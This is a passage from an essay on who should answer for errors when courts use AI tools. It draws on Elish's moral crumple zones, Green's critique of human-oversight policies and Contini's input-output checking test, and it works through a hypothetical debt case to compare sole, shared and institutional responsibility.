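Sole responsibility also gives judges an incentive to check AI output, since a judge who expected to share the blame with a vendor might check less carefully. Sir Colin Birss told a Law Society conference that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and used the summary in a judgment. According to Haynes Boone's *Guidance to Judicial Office Holders on Use of Artificial Intelligence*, he took "full personal responsibility" for it and explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one.

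Defenders of the rule can add that responsibility often comes with an office, even when the person who holds it was not at fault. A ship's captain may have to answer for a collision that happened while the captain was asleep. Judges have wide powers and secure jobs, so it isn't absurd to ask them to answer for some mistakes that other people made.

One way to make this burden fairer is to keep AI further from the decision. *La transformation numérique de la justice* (2025) describes a French report that rejected every use of AI as a decision aid, on the grounds that judges must keep their full role and case law must be free to develop. The paper adds that language models are limited because they are trained on published judgments, not on the hearings or the exchanges between the parties. A model may also give too much weight to thin first-instance rulings because there are so many of them.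 If a court followed this advice, its judges would have fewer outputs to answer for. But the court would probably still use software to transcribe, search and sort, and judges would have to answer for those outputs too.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Ethical Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in Judiciary* (2025) assigns ultimate responsibility to judges and other legal professionals, and says they should demand explanations of how an AI system reached its output. But the vendor can refuse to provide one, and a language model's explanation of its own output may be wrong. Judges may then have to bear responsibility for something they cannot control.

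The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has studied this mismatch in nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the nearest human protects the system's reputation.

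One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank and shut off pumps that the reactor needed. A clogged pipe connected with the accident had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. News reports mostly blamed "human error", meaning error by the operators, not by the people who designed the control room or postponed the repair.

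The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and the crew reacted wrongly. All 228 people on board died. Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun to replace the parts, though not yet on this plane. American news coverage still concentrated on the pilots.

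Elish connects such cases to a decades-old US aviation rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. The pilot has kept that responsibility even though designers and software have since taken over much of the control. Rules that hold only the judge responsible for AI-assisted decisions have a similar structure.

The comparison has limits, some of which Elish states herself. She writes about how the public assigns blame, which may differ from how the law does. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians who operated it couldn't see the fault, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Judges also have more time than pilots, since they can usually adjourn, question the parties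 or go back to the file.

Blame for errors in court doesn't always fall on the judge either. The two US federal judges who issued orders with AI errors attributed them to an intern and a law clerk, and lawyers paid the fines in Georgia and California. Judges also have broad immunity from claims for damages, so the losing party often bears the consequences of an error. The Post Office scandal in Britain, which The Justice Gap cites as a failure of outsourcing, fits Elish's pattern better. The Post Office relied on records from its faulty Horizon accounting system to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches, blaming them for missing money.

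Elish's argument matters most for preventing errors, because a penalty works best on someone who can address the cause. If a court reprimands ten judges who relied on the same faulty summary tool, they may read more carefully for a while, but none of them can repair the tool, and the next judge who uses it will get the same kind of output.

### How oversight can excuse a poor tool

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect. He also argues that the policies make bad tools easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any criticism of a tool by pointing to the person who checks it.

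The Loomis case is one of Green's examples. Relying mainly on the judge's caution as a safeguard let Wisconsin keep using secret risk scores that nobody had validated on its own population. Green also discusses Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him. The police chief blamed poor detective work. That was fair, since the officers should have investigated further, but it drew attention away from the software.

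Lack of time also makes oversight harder. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes a source as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. A policy can require a person to check every output without giving them time to do it.

Green would make the institution show that its oversight works. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that kind of decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green wants agencies to stop treating human involvement as proof of safety, though he doesn't want to remove people from decisions.

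His view of human ability may be too pessimistic when applied to judges. In the Dane County trial, the judge's own decisions were better than the tool's recommendations. A judge who catches half of a tool's errors is still useful. Public approval can also give authority to a poor tool, particularly if voters like its results.

Waiting for good evidence on every tool might also leave courts without useful transcription software for years. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns* describes research that found the justice system adopting AI faster than anyone could independently evaluate its effects. For tools that score defendants or select evidence, though, this finding supports Green, because a judge can't allow for an error rate that nobody has measured.

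### Can the judge check the output against the input?

Elish and Green show why a judge's responsibility can be hollow, but they don't say which court tools a judge can fairly answer for. Francesco Contini, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, proposes a test in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Humans, Law and Technology Interactions* (2020). He begins with older software, such as electronic filing and case management systems, which follows fixed rules, so developers and owners can answer for how it works. With AI, he argues, this accountability passes to the users, even though they understand the system less well.

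He also warns that whoever owns court software can gain a share of control over the procedure. A written rule leaves a judge or clerk some room to interpret it, while software applies one interpretation every time. If an online form accepts only certain kinds of claim, a user cannot submit any other kind, even with a good argument for allowing it.

In *AI Accountability in Judicial Proceedings*, Contini, Ontanu and Velicogna (2024) separate agency (carrying out a task) from accountability (having to justify the result). When a court gives a task to an opaque tool, agency moves to the tool but accountability stays with the judge. They accept this separation if the judge can compare the output with the input with reasonable effort, in which case even a tool that nobody can explain may do no harm.

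Transcription passes their test. In many Italian courts, the judge dictates the record of the hearing to speech recognition software, and a second screen shows the text to the lawyers and parties. They can ask for a correction immediately, while everyone remembers what the judge said, and nobody has to know how the software recognises speech.

The judge alone could probably bear responsibility for a newer English use of AI too. According to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), judges write a judgment in the normal way and then use AI to suggest changes that would make it anonymous. The judge knows the original text well and can accept or refuse each suggestion. Names that the tool missed are harder to spot, but the judge can find them by reading one document.

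Responsibility is harder to assign for tools that analyse case law. Contini and colleagues compare two of these tools. The first, Sentenze Web, is the database of Italy's Court of Cassation and finds judgments by fixed criteria such as year, chamber and keyword. If it left out rulings that disagreed with the majority view, the court could be held accountable for the omission. The judge would be accountable for the search and for how they used the results in the judgment.

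Smart Sentencing, a German research project, uses machine learning to classify criminal judgments and show how courts usually sentence similar cases. Judges are supposed to upload their judgments and correct the system's suggested classifications. This should take only a few minutes, but busy judges may approve the suggestions without looking. The system also changes as it learns, so a judge who receives a set of similar cases can't easily tell whether important ones are missing. Contini and colleagues suggest that groups of judges check classifications together, and that outside experts assess the system before and during its use. These checks could make it reasonable to hold the judge accountable, but they require money and time that the tool may not justify.

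Risk scores fail the test. Besides COMPAS, Contini and colleagues discuss RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend or break the terms of their release. Its full version has 43 risk factors, but the professionals who use it don't know how much each one counts, and many prisoners don't know that the assessment exists. The professionals must justify changing a rating but not accepting it, and they change fewer than 5% of ratings. This doesn't prove that they accept wrong scores, but it is what one would expect from people who have no good way to challenge the result.

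RisCanvi and probably COMPAS use ordinary statistics, so Contini and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from opacity, whether or not a tool counts as AI. They contrast these systems with Finland's unofficial guidelines for sentencing drunk drivers, simple tables that judges wrote and revise together. The tables also influence sentences, but judges know what they contain and why.

The authors doubt that the EU AI Act solves the problem. Its outside assessments can show how well a system performs across many people, but a judge has to decide about one person and still can't verify that person's score.

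Requiring judges to be able to check every tool they use may be too strict. Courts rely on DNA tests and breathalysers without judges repeating the chemistry. However, a laboratory has to answer for its methods, and the defence can question an expert about them. The comparison therefore supports using some tools that judges can't check, provided that someone else answers for their reliability.

Contini's test also depends heavily on when the output is checked and how long checking takes. Correcting dictated minutes in the courtroom takes seconds, but checking a transcript of a three-hour hearing a month later could take three hours. A file summary passes only in part, because links to the sources expose invented facts but not omissions.

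An AI output can influence a judge too much even when checking it against the case file reveals no errors. Karin Schwartz (2026), in *The art of judging in the era of AI*, warns of "discretion flattening", in which a persuasive AI analysis narrows the range of results that the judge seriously considers. Its citations could all be correct, and another judge working without it might still have reached a different and equally lawful result.

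### One wrong judgment with three possible causes

Suppose a lender sues a borrower for £3,000, and the law gives the lender six years from the last payment to sue. The borrower says she stopped paying eight years ago. The court's summary tool reports a payment four years ago and cites a bank statement. The judge orders her to pay. The entry on the statement was actually a bank charge, so the lender sued too late.

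There are three possible explanations:

- The judge had half an hour for the case but didn't open the statement.
- Administrators had set a quota that left four minutes per case, and checking the statement properly would have brought the total to ten.
- The technical team had changed the model without retesting it. The old version linked to the original statement, while the new one linked to an extract that listed the charge as a payment. The judge followed the link and saw what looked like confirmation.

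The judge could be solely responsible, whatever the explanation. A court could instead divide the duties so that each person answers for what they control. Or the institution could answer first, and the judge only for personal fault, such as carelessness or bad faith.

| Cause | Judge alone | Shared duties | Institution first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge didn't read the statement | Judge answers | Judge answers | Court answers to the borrower; judge answers for personal fault |
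| Quota left four minutes per case | Judge answers | Administrators answer for the quota; judge answers for not reporting the problem | Court answers; judge probably not at personal fault |
| Technical team didn't retest the new model | Judge answers | Technical team answers, with any manager who approved the release | Court answers; judge not at personal fault |

The borrower can appeal under all three models, because the judgment is still the judge's decision. The models differ in who has to explain the error and prevent similar ones.

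If the judge didn't read the statement, holding the judge alone responsible works well. The judge had the document and time to read it, and reading it would have prevented the error. Dividing the duties adds nothing here, and would do harm if it let the judge blame the software.

The quota is a harder problem because a judge who spends four minutes per case can decide 90 cases in a six-hour day, but one who spends ten minutes can decide only 36, leaving 54 sets of parties to wait. A defender of sole responsibility would reply that the judge should refuse to sign anything unchecked and let the backlog grow. That is right for the borrower, but it asks one judge to resist a policy that affects every judge in the building, and it gives administrators no reason to change the quota until someone resists. Under shared duties, the judge must report that there isn't enough time to check, and administrators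 must then lower the quota, limit the tool or justify keeping both.

Holding the judge solely responsible is least convincing when the technical team has changed the model, since the judge did check. At ten minutes per file, a team could have repeated its test on 200 old files in about 33 hours. If judges had to find every original document themselves, at three minutes per case, a court with 1,000 such cases a month would spend 50 hours a month doing so. Judges should still check the documents that decide a case, but the technical team can prevent this particular fault with less work.

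Making the court answer first, as an institution, suits the borrower best, because she can go to it without knowing anything about quotas or models. But a court that answers as a single body may apologise, pay from public funds and leave the quota unchanged. If a ministry has to answer for the court's errors, it may ask for more control over how judges work. Judges might also check less if they thought the institution would protect them, although holding them responsible for personal fault should limit this.

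Several things may go wrong in the same case. The judge may have only four minutes, skip the statement and be using an untested model. A court can then ask whether each person did what their own duty required, without having to decide that the judge was 20% responsible and the technical team 50%. Shared duties work best here, and the court can still act as one institution in dealing with the borrower while it works out internally who failed.

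### When everyone points to someone else

Sharing responsibility could leave nobody responsible. The judge might blame the summary, and the technical team might reply that the judge should have read the statement. Administrators could say that the vendor promised an accurate product, and the vendor could say that its contract requires human review. They could all be partly right. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's discussion of this "problem of many hands" in the Therac-25 accidents, where the number of programmers and executives involved obscured the responsibility of key individuals. If only the judge is responsible, the borrower at least knows whom to blame, so a court that shares duties carelessly could leave her worse off.

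JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, criticises public authorities for a "hands-off" approach to the companies to which they outsource services. In one of its examples, reported by the Justice Gap, a provider assessed the vulnerability of homeless people for £40 each without meeting them. JUSTICE's *Beyond the Blame Game* calls for more accountability from providers, but also for authorities to oversee training, collect proper information about the service and ensure that it respects people's rights. By the same reasoning, a court that hires a vendor to test a tool would still have a duty to find out whether the tests took place.

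The simplest protection is to name one owner for each duty in advance and to define the duty as something a person either did or didn't do. A duty to "repeat the 200-file test before releasing a new model" is much harder to dispute or evade than a duty to "ensure that the tool is accurate". If nobody owns a duty, it should fall to the head of court administration, who then has a strong reason to assign it.

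Missing records should count against whoever had to keep them. If the technical team can't produce a test report for the new model, the borrower shouldn't have to prove that the team skipped the test. The court should also give her one place to complain and a deadline for its reply, not refer her to the vendor. A body with the power to demand documents, preferably inside the judiciary, could then question the person responsible for each duty.

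Named owners would be particularly useful in England because the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary expects senior judges to work with the Judicial Office, HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI. Without a named owner, an updated model could go without retesting because each group leaves it to the others.

A named owner can also become a new moral crumple zone. If a court names a junior technician as the owner of testing but lets a manager release the model anyway, the technician replaces the judge as the person who is blamed without having control. Before naming anyone, the court should ask whether that person could stop the release. If not, the duty belongs to the manager. If a small court has only one technician for all its tools, a national team should own the testing and the local court should own the decision to switch on the new version.
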